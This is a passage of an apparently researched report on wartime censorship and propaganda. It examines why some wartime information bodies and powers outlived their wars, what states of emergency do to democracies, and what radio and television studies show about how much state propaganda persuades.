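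Since 1945 prosecutors have used the Espionage Act mainly against spies and people who leak secrets. In 1971 President Richard Nixon's administration used it against Daniel Ellsberg, who had given newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. Higgs's theory fits the Act better than it fits the wartime offices. The Act needed no staff or budget of its own, and it stayed in force because Congress never repealed it.

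Britain's wartime press rules came under the Defence of the Realm Act, which applied only during the war. But the government could set the official end of the war, and it chose 31 August 1921, almost three years after the armistice. By then Parliament had carried over some of the emergency rules into the Official Secrets Act 1920, which had no expiry date and stayed in force until 2023.

Many of the people who had run the campaigns took their methods into business. Edward Bernays, who had directed the Committee on Public Information's Latin American news service, and Carl Byoir, one of Creel's deputies, helped found American public relations. In the Second World War the advertising industry formed a council to promote war bonds and other government campaigns. The industry still supports it as the Ad Council. This transfer of skills resembles Coyne and Hall's human-capital channel, except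 that the skills went mainly to companies, which do not work for whoever holds office.

### Japan: the mergers that outlived defeat

Japan's wartime government used its economic mobilisation powers to merge newspapers, aiming to leave one in each prefecture outside the biggest cities. By the end of 1942 it had reduced many hundreds of dailies to about 55. In Hokkaido, eleven papers became the Hokkaido Shimbun. The mergers saved paper and left the censors with far fewer editors to supervise. The government also cut the number of press clubs, groups of reporters attached to ministries and police headquarters that dated back to the 1890s, and brought their membership under official supervision.

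After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the American-led occupation abolished the wartime press controls within weeks, and the 1947 constitution forbids censorship. The occupiers ran their own censorship, which they did not let newspapers mention, until they ended it in 1949.

The merged newspapers survived all this without any law to protect them. They owned the presses, the delivery networks and the local advertising market. Publishers started many new papers after the war, and most failed. The Hokkaido Shimbun and several other merged papers are still the leading dailies in their regions.

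Japan's press clubs survived because they suited both officials and member newspapers. Officials had a predictable group of reporters to brief, and the newspapers had desks inside the ministry and an advantage over non-members. Magazines, freelancers and foreign correspondents long struggled to get in, and in 2002 the European Union asked Japan to open the system.

The clubs probably made political reporting more cautious. In 1974 a monthly magazine, Bungei Shunju, published the investigation into Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka's finances that helped to force him out, while the newspapers whose reporters saw him daily had not covered the subject. But in 1988 the Asahi Shimbun, a leading club newspaper, revealed that a company called Recruit had sold cheap shares to politicians, and Prime Minister Noboru Takeshita resigned the next year. The Liberal Democratic Party has governed for most of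 the time since 1955. Tame political reporting may have helped it a little, but a divided opposition, rural votes and decades of economic growth explain much more. Japan kept a large part of its wartime media structure and still gained a far freer press than before the war.

### Israel's power to ban foreign broadcasters

In April 2024, six months into the Gaza war, Israel's parliament voted 71 to 10 to let the communications minister shut down foreign broadcasters that threaten state security. The target was Al Jazeera, which belongs to Qatar. As originally passed, the law allowed orders of up to 45 days, which could be renewed any number of times, and it was due to lapse on 31 July 2024 or when the state of emergency ended, whichever came first (International IDEA, 2024).

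The Knesset has repeatedly extended the authorities' power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security. In 2025 it voted 16 to 2 to extend the power to 30 November, according to JNS's *Knesset extends Al Jazeera ban six more months* (2025). The Gaza ceasefire followed in October, and on 1 December the Knesset ended the state of emergency. About three weeks later it voted 22 to 10 to keep the power until 31 December 2027, with or without an emergency. The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities' power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security* (2025) adds that a ban now lasts 90 days and that one favourable opinion from a security agency is enough to support it. The communications minister, Shlomo Karhi, wrote that terrorist channels were unacceptable in normal times too.

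With an expiry clause, a power ends if lawmakers do nothing, instead of continuing by default. The clause does not guarantee that many lawmakers will pay attention. Of the Knesset's 120 members, 81 voted on the original law, 18 on the 2025 extension and 32 on the amendment that removed the link to the emergency.

On 26 January 2026 the Israeli government renewed the bans on Al Jazeera and Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese channel with links to Hezbollah, for another 90 days. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ calls on Israel to lift ban on foreign journalists* (2026) called for an end to all such restrictions. On 18 October, at its last meeting before the general election, the government approved three more months on the advice of the security services. NEWSru.co.il summarised an Israeli research centre's report on captured documents that describe Hamas influencing Al Jazeera's coverage, in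 one case by telling the channel not to use the word "massacre" for a Palestinian rocket that had fallen short and hit Palestinians. The centre works closely with Israel's intelligence community, so its report is hardly neutral, but the documents, if genuine, give the ban on Al Jazeera a real security basis.

Late in October 2026 a district court judge approved the restrictions on Al Jazeera and Al Mayadeen for the thirteenth time, as Oren Persico reported in *המחוזי אישר בפעם ה-13 הגבלת שידורי אל-ג'זירה ואל-מיאדין* (2026). After examining evidence that the channels could not see, the judge found a factual basis for real harm to state security and held that it therefore did not matter that the war had stopped. The ruling follows fairly directly from the wording the Knesset adopted in December 2025. Under the 2024 wording, the power to restrict the channels would have lapsed with the emergency.

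Secret evidence makes such approvals hard to assess. In June a Supreme Court justice, Yechiel Kasher, agreed with Al Jazeera that a legal fight should not take place "in the dark", but said security required the secrecy. After reading the classified material himself, he advised the channel to withdraw its appeal, according to Persico. Al Jazeera says it cannot defend itself against accusations it is not allowed to read.

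The bans have restricted the channels' reporting from Israel more than they have kept Israelis from watching. By August the channels' correspondents could no longer work in the country, but Persico found that the broadcasts were still available by satellite and online, and that TikTok had ignored an order to block Al Jazeera's live streams. In May 2024 officials also used the law to seize a camera from the Associated Press because the American agency supplied pictures to Al Jazeera, but they returned it within hours after the United States objected.

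Israel's wartime law banning Al Jazeera is still in force after the war, but by the tests for domestic repurposing it shows only weak signs of misuse. Its purpose is at least partly security, and incumbents gain little from it because few of their potential voters rely on the channel. Netanyahu had threatened to close Al Jazeera's Jerusalem office in 2017, but the ban got enough votes to pass only during the war. The current ban expires in early 2027, when the newly elected Knesset can decide whether to keep the power.

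### Israeli media disputes that began before the war

Karhi's broadcasting law of 2026 could affect Israeli democracy more than the ban on foreign channels, but it is poor evidence about wartime controls. He published his plans for it in the summer of 2023, before the Hamas attack. The law covers Israel's own commercial channels and is justified on grounds of competition and regulation, not security.

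The Knesset passed the broadcasting law by 53 votes to 48 in July 2026, on the last day before dissolution. It would replace the Second Authority, which regulates commercial television and radio, with a new authority. The communications minister would appoint six of its nine council members from the recommendations of a search committee chaired by his ministry's director-general. Globes' *Court freezes new broadcasting law; Karhi* (2026) adds that the law also lifts limits on cross-ownership and ends the structural separation between channels and their news companies. A politician who wanted friendlier television could use those changes even in peacetime.

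Opponents went to court at once, and a High Court judge froze the provisions due to take effect that summer. Karhi said he would not cooperate with the proceedings. On 29 October the court ordered the government to explain by 7 January 2027 why the law should not be cancelled, and kept it suspended until then. Nine justices will hear the case, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court demands answers on Israel's media law*.

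In a separate dispute over the existing regulator, the government appointed new members to the Second Authority's council in March 2026. In May the Supreme Court barred them from meeting while it considered petitions that called the appointments political. The cabinet voted unanimously on 5 July not to obey, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli gov't to ignore Supreme Court freeze on media regulator*. Open defiance of a court is a more serious warning sign than anything in the Al Jazeera case, and it too had no wartime justification.

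After the election on 27 October changed the balance, the opposition chose repeal of Karhi's law as its first bill (Baruch, 2026, *Opposition's first bill*). Karhi, whose law had passed against legal advice, demanded that the Knesset postpone the vote until it had fixed procedural flaws. The repeal passed its first reading by 51 votes to 32 (The Jerusalem Post, *Repeal of Karhi's Broadcasting Law approved in Knesset first reading*). A Knesset committee then approved it for its final votes, and Karhi had to leave the room during the committee stage (The Jerusalem Post, *Knesset panel approves repeal of controversial broadcasting law for final votes*). The opposition did not target the wartime ban on foreign broadcasters first, which is some indication that the ban threatens Israeli politicians less than Karhi's law does.

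### Conditions for survival

| Body or power | Legal expiry | Who controlled its budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Committee on Public Information | None of its own | President's emergency fund, then Congress | Closed 1919 |
| British Press Bureau and first Ministry of Information | Emergency rules ended with the official war, 1921 | Treasury and Parliament | Closed 1918–1919 |
| US Office of Censorship | Powers for wartime only | Congress | Closed 1945 |
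| US Office of War Information | None of its own | Congress | Closed 1945, overseas work moved |
| Second British Ministry of Information | None of its own | Treasury and Parliament | Became a peacetime office, closed 2012 |
| Japan's merged newspapers | Nothing that undid the mergers | Private owners | Many survive |
| Japan's press clubs | None | Member newspapers, with rooms in ministries | Survive |
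| Israel's military censor | None | The army | Survives |
| Israel's ban on foreign broadcasters | July 2024, now December 2027 | Needs very little money | In force |

How a wartime information body is funded seems to matter more to its survival than whether it has an expiry date. Every office that closed quickly depended on funds that a legislature could refuse, and Congress nearly ended the Office of War Information's domestic branch during the war. Parliament, however, chose to keep funding the British successor office. Japan's newspapers were supported by their own revenue and Israel's ban costs almost nothing, so neither needed an annual budget vote to survive. Britain's Information Research Department, partly funded from a secret budget, lasted almost thirty years.

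Survival also depends on who would lose from closure. Creel's volunteers and most of the journalists in the American offices had other jobs, but the owners of Japan's merged newspapers would have lost regional monopolies.

Expiry clauses have a poor record in this group. Only the ban on foreign broadcasters was set to expire on a fixed calendar date, and the Knesset has already pushed that date back by more than three years. Such clauses do sometimes work eventually. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wide access to business records for a limited period. It renewed the power repeatedly, but the power lapsed in March 2020.

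A stronger design would require a larger majority for each renewal. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should need a simple majority at first, then 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. When the Knesset extended the law in December 2025, for at least the third time, 69 percent of those voting supported it, which would have fallen short at the 80 percent stage. Tying a power to the end of a war is weaker, because governments can delay the official end, as Britain's did until 1921, or remove the condition.

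Nine cases from four countries can't establish any of this firmly. Most are well known, which favours bodies that were either very large or unusually long-lived. All the offices that closed quickly were American or British and belonged to wars that ended in clear victories, so the refusal to fund them may have mattered less than the end of the war. Ukraine's United News will be a useful test because parliament approves its funding every year, but some of its channels depend on that money and the war may not have a clear end.

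## Whether states of emergency lead to democratic decline

Wartime censorship usually comes with rule by decree, wider powers of arrest and sometimes postponed elections, and the legal basis for all of these is often a state of emergency. Political scientists have measured what happens to democracies under emergencies much more thoroughly than they have measured the effects of censorship, so the research on emergencies is the best statistical evidence on the later steps of the route to autocracy.

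### The 75 percent finding

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, after controlling for other influences such as economic development and inequality. They measured democracy with the Electoral Democracy Index from V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries' political institutions. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings of elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. A decline counts if the score falls by at least 0.1 in total over a continuous period, so both a sudden coup and slow erosion under an elected leader can qualify. An emergency counts if the government formally declared one.

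An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the figure at 59 percent. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the revision presumably reflects changes in the data or the model. The estimate changed enough between versions that it is best treated as approximate.

The absolute risk of decline is much less dramatic. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney report 54 cases of decline. If all 60 countries had been democracies for all 43 years, there would be 2,580 country-years, so the rate of decline is at least 2 percent a year. It is probably nearer 3 percent, because many of the countries became democratic only in the 1980s or 1990s.

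Suppose the risk that a democratic decline begins is 2 percent a year without an emergency. A 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent, and the 2019 estimate would raise it to 3.2 percent. Over a two-year emergency, the 75 percent increase would raise the risk from about 4 percent to about 7 percent, or three extra declines per hundred emergencies. Over ten years, it would raise the risk from 18 to 30 percent. If the estimate is causal, the danger grows from modest in a short emergency to serious in a permanent one.

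The study also found that 86 percent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. But most declines end that way. In a count published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), 60 of 75 democracies that underwent autocratization, or 80 percent, became autocracies. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different sets of cases and the second includes countries that had emergencies. It suggests that emergencies matter more for whether a decline starts than for how it ends.

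### Leaders who were already undermining democracy

A leader who plans to dismantle democracy has good reasons to declare an emergency, so the emergency may be a sign of the danger rather than its cause. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this in the 2019 version of their paper by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and may also make it worse.

Fairly modest differences between leaders could produce the whole 75 percent gap. Suppose that emergencies do no harm and that one democracy in ten has a leader who intends to undermine it. These leaders have an emergency in force 30 percent of the time, and other leaders 12 percent. The yearly risk of decline is 11 percent under the first group and 1 percent under the second. Decline would then begin in 3.2 percent of emergency years and 1.8 percent of other years, a gap of 75 percent before rounding. Controlling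 for wealth and inequality would not remove the gap, because neither measures a leader's intentions.

Lührmann and Rooney do argue that emergencies themselves cause harm. An emergency gives a leader legal powers and a respectable argument for needing them, whereas an open seizure of power could set off an uprising or foreign intervention. They add that if such leaders later lose power, their successors have less incentive to restore the old rules while trying to establish themselves, which is close to the ratchet effect.

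The democracy index includes freedom of expression, so censoring the press during an emergency lowers a country's score even if elections and courts carry on as before. Part of the link between emergencies and decline may therefore be true by definition. Requiring a fall of 0.1 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Natural disasters help separate the two explanations because leaders do not choose when they happen. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found that in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies after natural disasters had no association with democratic decline, while emergencies over domestic, man-made events did. That is roughly what one would expect if leaders' intentions explained much of the 75 percent. But the difference could also arise because a riot gives a government a much better excuse than a flood to arrest its opponents.

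Research on a wider group of countries is less reassuring. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, an article from IGCC, a University of California research institute, covers nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021. It reports that repeated natural disasters can cause democratic backsliding, particularly where the state is less able to respond to public grievances, and calls emergency measures the "main culprit". Both findings could be true if emergencies mainly harm weaker democracies, which Peltz's sample excludes.

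Institutions also seem to matter. Peltz found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency rules had certain designs. *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?* compared human rights violations during and outside emergencies from 1981 to 2008, using emergencies that governments had officially reported under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. Autocracies committed more violations during emergencies, but democracies showed no statistically significant increase. Governments that report emergencies are probably more careful than those that don't, so this finding may make democracies look better than they are.

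### Five democracies that declined

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, Israel Democracy Institute, March 2026) examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, five countries where states of emergency coincided with democratic decline. Each had been a democracy for at least 15 consecutive years before its decline began and had scored at least 6 on V-Dem's scale of regime types. They differ in region, culture and system of government.

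The study finds that emergencies weakened democracy through three channels:

1. Formal emergency powers. Hungary's government repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency rules, and it created a separate "state of emergency due to migration" by ordinary law. It often used the resulting powers on matters unrelated to the crisis.
2. Powers that work like emergency powers but have another name. In 2000 Venezuela's National Assembly passed a temporary law that let President Hugo Chávez legislate by himself, and he issued 49 decrees under it.
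3. Emergency rhetoric. South Korean presidents described their opponents as enemies, or as collaborators with the enemy, against whom the state had to act urgently.

The statistics can miss the second and third channels. Lührmann and Rooney would count a country as having no emergency if its leader ruled through ordinary decrees without declaring one. If this happens often, their comparison understates the harm of emergency-style rule. A law limiting formal emergencies could also push a determined leader towards other tools.

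The comparison includes only countries that declined, so it can't show how often emergencies lead to decline. The Israel Democracy Institute says the combination of emergencies and decline "is not inevitable", that many democracies have come through emergencies intact, and that regimes can change without emergency powers. The Institute mentions Israel as an example but leaves it for a separate study. Israel was under a declared emergency for more than seventy years from its founding and held competitive elections throughout.

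Dagan and Benvenisty are most cautious about South Korea, the only one of the five countries that V-Dem still classes as a democracy. It also fits their theory awkwardly. President Yoon Suk-yeol attempted a sudden seizure of power in December 2024, but their narrow definition of autocratization excludes sudden coups, and they regard the risk of one in a stable, healthy democracy as close to zero. They could reply that South Korea's democracy had been eroding since 2013, under presidents of different parties, and was no longer healthy.

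### What control of the media contributed

Turkey closed more media under an emergency than any of the other four. The government declared the emergency in July 2016, days after a failed coup, and kept it for two years. A decree issued in its first week closed 45 newspapers, 16 television channels and 23 radio stations. The government said these outlets had links to the movement of Fethullah Gülen, the preacher it blamed for the coup. That autumn it also closed pro-Kurdish outlets such as the television channel İMC, which had no plausible part in the coup. By December, Turkey had 81 journalists in prison, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

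Besides the closures, the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups, according to a Good Authority article by the same researchers. In April 2017, under these conditions, voters approved a new constitution that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. The "yes" side won 51.4 percent, so the result would have changed if about 700,000 of the 49 million voters had switched. Control of the news could explain a margin that small, but so could other actions by the authorities, who imprisoned the leaders of the main pro-Kurdish party, restricted opposition rallies and accepted ballots without the official stamp.

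This referendum is the most likely case, among the five countries, of information control helping to entrench a ruler. But nobody can separate the effect of that control from the effect of the arrests, and much of the control did not depend on the emergency. In March 2016, four months before the coup attempt, a court put the newspaper Zaman under government-friendly trustees. In 2018 a businessman close to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan bought the Doğan group's newspapers and television channels in an ordinary commercial sale. Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, concludes that the emergency accelerated a process that had begun in 2011. Hungary's government also took over much of the media through friendly business owners, which required no emergency powers.

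In South Korea, the attempt to control the media failed within hours. President Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The martial law commander's first order banned "fake news" and political activity, including parliament's, and placed all media under military control. Prosecutors later accused the interior minister of telling the fire service to help cut off power and water to news organisations critical of the government, but nobody did so. Television showed soldiers arriving at parliament, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed video of his own journey there and called on the public to come. About two and a half hours after the declaration, parliament voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

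The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the failure of President Yoon's martial law in South Korea to fast public mobilisation, the work of parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces. Open media clearly helped the public mobilise, since Yoon sent troops to parliament and the election commission while newsrooms kept broadcasting. A more competent plotter would have tried to silence the newsrooms first, but that would have required more soldiers willing to obey.

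### Whether wars are different

Lührmann and Rooney illustrate their argument with emergencies in Venezuela, the Philippines and Turkey, none of which was a war between states. Few democracies have fought a major war on their own territory since 1974, so Lührmann and Rooney's average is weak evidence about a case like Ukraine's martial law. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro note that, in theory, war can unite citizens and sustain democratic resolve, but can also empower executives and suppress dissent.

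The public can see that a foreign invasion is real, which should make it safer than other emergencies. A leader who invents a domestic plot is harder to catch. But leaders can also provoke foreign threats. South Korean prosecutors charged Yoon with sending drones over North Korea's capital in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law.

Wars can also last much longer than floods or riots, and a conflict can harm democracy without anyone using a formal power. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, compares three ways that terrorism could lead to democratic decline: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the last two are more likely. In May 2025 Israel's attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, said that the government had greatly accelerated its changes to the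 political system under cover of the war, while public attention was elsewhere. She was not a neutral observer, since the government was trying to dismiss her. If she was right, public distraction had some of the effect that censorship would have in the route to autocracy that this report examines.

India comes closest to a case of wartime emergency powers leading to autocracy. It declared an emergency in December 1971, when war with Pakistan began, and passed a Defence of India Act. The fighting lasted 13 days, but the emergency was still in force in June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a second one over "internal disturbance", just after a court ruled her election to parliament invalid. Her government used rules made under the 1971 Act to impose prior censorship on newspapers, and parliament amended the constitution to limit judges' power to review emergencies.

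India created the power for a war, kept it afterwards and used it on its own public to protect the incumbent, Indira Gandhi. But in early 1977 she relaxed the censorship, called an election and lost, and her successors reversed the amendment. Censorship could not hide mass arrests or forced sterilisations from the people who experienced them. It may have hidden from Gandhi how unpopular she was, though this is hard to prove.

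### Separating information control from the other powers

None of these studies isolates the effect of information control. This is hard to do because most emergency constitutions that allow press censorship also allow other measures, such as searches, decrees and the use of the military. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* compares emergency provisions between countries and over time with an index that adds up six sub-indices, so two countries can have the same total score but very different powers over the press.

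The order in which institutions weaken offers some indirect evidence. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, tracked 31 variables through 69 episodes of decline between 1900 and 2021. Checks by other state bodies, such as courts and parliaments, usually weakened first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. If this pattern holds in wartime, a government that censors the press while its courts and parliament still work is departing from the usual order, and those institutions may be able to stop it. Israel's High Court overruled the military censor in 1989, for example. The pattern also fits the idea that control of the media helps to consolidate a decline already under way.

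Data from the Covid-19 pandemic could answer the question more directly. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, April 2020) rated governments' emergency responses on nine criteria, two of which covered restrictions on the media and punishments for breaking them. It put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline, 34 at medium risk and 47 at low risk. Hungary had just passed a law that let the government rule by decree indefinitely and threatened up to five years in prison for some reporting on the pandemic.

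These ratings were forecasts, and the index can't show which measure caused any decline, because each country's rating depends on its worst score on any of the nine criteria. The index also moved countries that were already declining up one level, so the ratings include the assumption that earlier decline makes abuse more likely. A researcher could use the separate scores to match countries that broke only the media standards with similar countries that met all nine, then compare what happened at the next two elections. The outcome should be one that doesn't count censorship itself as decline, such as whether incumbents lost and left office. There may be too few media-only cases for a firm answer, and a pandemic gives governments less reason to censor than a war does.

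## How much state propaganda changed minds before AI

Differences in broadcast reception offer a cleaner test of the effects of information control than states of emergency do. A hill can block a radio station in one village and leave it audible in the next. If the villages are otherwise alike and their people later vote or behave differently, the station is probably the reason. Researchers have used this method to study Nazi radio, Russian television in Ukraine, and the Rwandan station that urged listeners to commit genocide. These studies, along with research on Russian audiences since 2022, are the baseline for judging AI persuasion.

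### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is the share of people exposed to a message, and not already convinced, who change their view or behaviour because of it. It lets researchers compare campaigns that reached very different numbers of people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of evidence on voters, consumers, donors and investors, calculate it as

f = 100 × [(yT − yC) / (eT − eC)] × 1 / (1 − y0)

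T is the group that the message reached, and C is the comparison group, which it reached less or not at all. In each group, y is the share that shows the behaviour and e is the share that received the message. The share that would have shown the behaviour without any message is y0.

Suppose a pro-government channel reaches 30 percent of voters in towns with good reception and 10 percent in towns with poor reception. The government wins 34 percent of the vote where reception is good and 33 percent where it is poor. Good reception therefore increased the channel's reach by 20 percentage points and the government's vote share by one point, so the channel changed the votes of about 5 percent of the additional viewers (0.01 / 0.20). About 33 percent would have voted for the government anyway, so dividing 5 percent by the remaining 67 percent gives a persuasion rate of about 7.5 percent, or roughly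 one in thirteen of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted for the government.

Researchers rarely know y0, so they usually substitute yC. In this example some people in the poor-reception towns watched too, so the true y0 is 32.5 percent and the rate is 7.4 percent, which barely changes the result. More seriously, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, by the economists Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee, shows that the usual formula often overstates the causal rate. The paper defines that rate as the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts because of it. The formula also measures only net change, so a broadcast that wins over some people and drives away just as many has a rate of zero, even if it changed many minds.

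DellaVigna and Gentzkow report these rates:

| Message | Behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News on cable in American towns, 2000 | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
| Independent channel NTV in Russia, 1999 | Voting against the government | 10.2% |
| Free subscription to the Washington Post, 2005 | Voting Democratic | 20.0% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, 1998 | Voting at all | 15.6% |
| Postcards in the same campaign | Voting at all | 1.0% |

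Researchers have concluded that partisan news persuades about 10 to 20 percent of the people it could persuade. The Washington Post figure is the weakest of their estimates, because it relies on what voters said they had done, and people who received the right-wing Washington Times also became somewhat more Democratic. A study of American newspapers from 1868 to 1940 found no significant effect of partisan papers on the Republican vote.

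The credibility of a source also affects how much it persuades. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study in which newspaper endorsements moved voters only when a paper backed a party it usually opposed. By that logic, praise for a government on its own channel should persuade few people. But some people fail to discount a biased source. Small investors followed stock analysts' recommendations of companies that were also their employers' clients, while large investors ignored them. This resembles Guriev and Treisman's division between an informed elite and a public that is easier to mislead.

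Propaganda that persuades 10 percent of the opponents it reaches could decide a close election but could not rescue an unpopular government. Suppose state television reaches 40 percent of voters and half of all voters oppose the government. The broadcasts would win over 2 percent of the electorate (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1) and change the margin by four points. Turkey's 2017 referendum passed by less than three. The real gain would probably be smaller, because opponents of a government tend to avoid its channels.

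### Nazi radio before and after 1933

From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it and largely kept the Nazis off the air. Within a few weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis controlled the same transmitters. This rapid switch makes German radio unusually useful for research on propaganda. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals.

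In the election of September 1930, the Nazi vote rose from 2.6 to 18.3 percent nationally, but it grew more slowly where people could receive the radio. By the election of 5 March 1933, less than five weeks after Hitler took office, radio was helping the Nazis. Their national vote rose from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent. Radio was only one cause of that increase, since the government was also arresting Communists and its stormtroopers were attacking opponents. Even with these advantages, the Nazis fell short of a majority and needed a coalition partner.

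Radio later helped the Nazi party recruit members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect depended on what listeners already believed. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they reduced hostile acts against Jews where antisemitism had historically been weak.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, during a civil war, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which members of the extremist movement had founded a year earlier, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

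Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate how much the station RTLM contributed to participation in the genocide. He calculated whether the signal reached each 90-metre square of land, and from this the share of each of 1,065 villages that could receive it. He then compared villages within the same district, controlling for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 510,000 nationwide.

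A village with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than a village with none. Reception of the government's other station, the much less extreme Radio Rwanda, had no significant effect. This suggests that RTLM's content mattered, and that reception was not just a sign of some other difference between villages. Nationwide, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants in the genocide, or 10 percent, to RTLM. The share was 29 percent for militia violence and 6.5 percent for violence by other civilians. Most of the effect on militias appeared in villages near those with reception, probably because militia members who had heard the broadcasts recruited their neighbours.

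These 51,000 people were less than 1 percent of a population of about seven million. Propaganda that barely changes public opinion can therefore be catastrophic if it mobilises a small number of violent people. A ruler who wants to stay in office through elections needs to persuade far more people.

It is also unclear how many of the 51,000 changed their minds about Tutsis. The broadcasts told listeners that the government would not punish killers, that they could take their victims' property, and that Hutus who refused to take part counted as accomplices of the enemy. A listener could have joined in out of greed or fear without believing anything new about Tutsis.

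Other researchers think the station mattered less. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, argues that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. Most of those he interviewed said radio was not the main reason they joined. Straus accepts that it spurred on some hardliners, who then recruited others face to face. This is compatible with an estimate of 10 percent.

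Gordon Danning objects to the method in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech. He points out that reception is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans often gathered to listen where the signal was good and many worked on high slopes. He also found that adding reception to the statistical model barely improved its predictions of violence. Neither point weakens the estimate much. If people in villages with poor reception found ways to listen, the two groups were more alike than they looked, which would normally make the effect seem smaller than it was. And a factor that caused one-tenth of the participation could easily add little to predictions that already account for a village's population, location and district. The evidence for ordinary civilians is weaker, however, because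 the effect on them was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

The station's effect on violence was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Higher literacy reduced the effect similarly, perhaps because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

### Russian television in Ukraine, and when propaganda backfires

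In 2014, Russian television signals reached north-eastern Ukraine, where the terrain let some towns receive them clearly while neighbouring towns got nothing. Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections that year, just after Russia had annexed Crimea and while Russian-backed separatists were fighting in the east. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) combined precinct-level election results with a survey of what people watched, thought and voted for.

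Russian television increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties overall. It was more likely to sway people who had supported such candidates before, while those who disliked Russia either did not respond or turned further against it. The survey indicated that the broadcasts changed attitudes rather than only bringing existing supporters out to vote.

The overall result therefore depends on how many viewers in the area are already sympathetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broadcast wins over 10 percent of sympathetic viewers and drives away 4 percent of hostile ones. Where 70 percent of viewers are sympathetic, the sender gains 5.8 points (7 minus 1.2). Where only 20 percent are sympathetic, it loses 1.2 points (2 minus 3.2). The part of Ukraine in the study had historically voted for pro-Russian candidates, so the same broadcasts would probably have done worse in the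 west of the country.

Enemy broadcasts can backfire even when they aren't aimed at the people who hear them. Serbian public radio is aimed at Serbs, but Croats near the border can also receive it. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014) that Croatian villages with reception gave more votes to an extreme nationalist party. This matters for the security case for blocking enemy media, which is strongest where many people already sympathise with the enemy.

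Political scientists disagree about how common backfire is. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, claims that persuasive information moves everyone's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. His evidence comes largely from experiments that show people policy arguments, which seldom come from a state that has just seized part of the reader's country. This may explain much of the disagreement. Hostility to the sender is a more plausible cause of backfire than disagreement with the argument. If so, a home government's propaganda should backfire mainly among people who already distrust that government, and it would provoke fewer people if it hid its source.

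### Russian viewers since 2022

Russian state television has had more than four years to persuade Russians to support a war, with almost no domestic competition on air, but it has been losing its audience. About 60 percent of Russians named television as their main source of information when the full-scale invasion began, and 55 percent did in 2024, according to surveys cited by the analysis site Re: Russia. *The Kremlin Is Losing Its Main Propaganda Outlet* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, puts the figure at 47 percent by early 2026. It also reports that the share who never watch or have no television had risen from 18 to 33 percent since early 2022. The agency works for a party to the war, but its figures continue the trend in the Russian surveys.

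Approval of Vladimir Putin stayed high as Russians watched less television. In polls by the Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, it rose from 71 percent in February 2022 to 83 percent in March and stayed near or above 80 percent through 2025. Television may therefore matter less than it seems, or the state may have reached former viewers online. Russians may also have been afraid to tell pollsters the truth.

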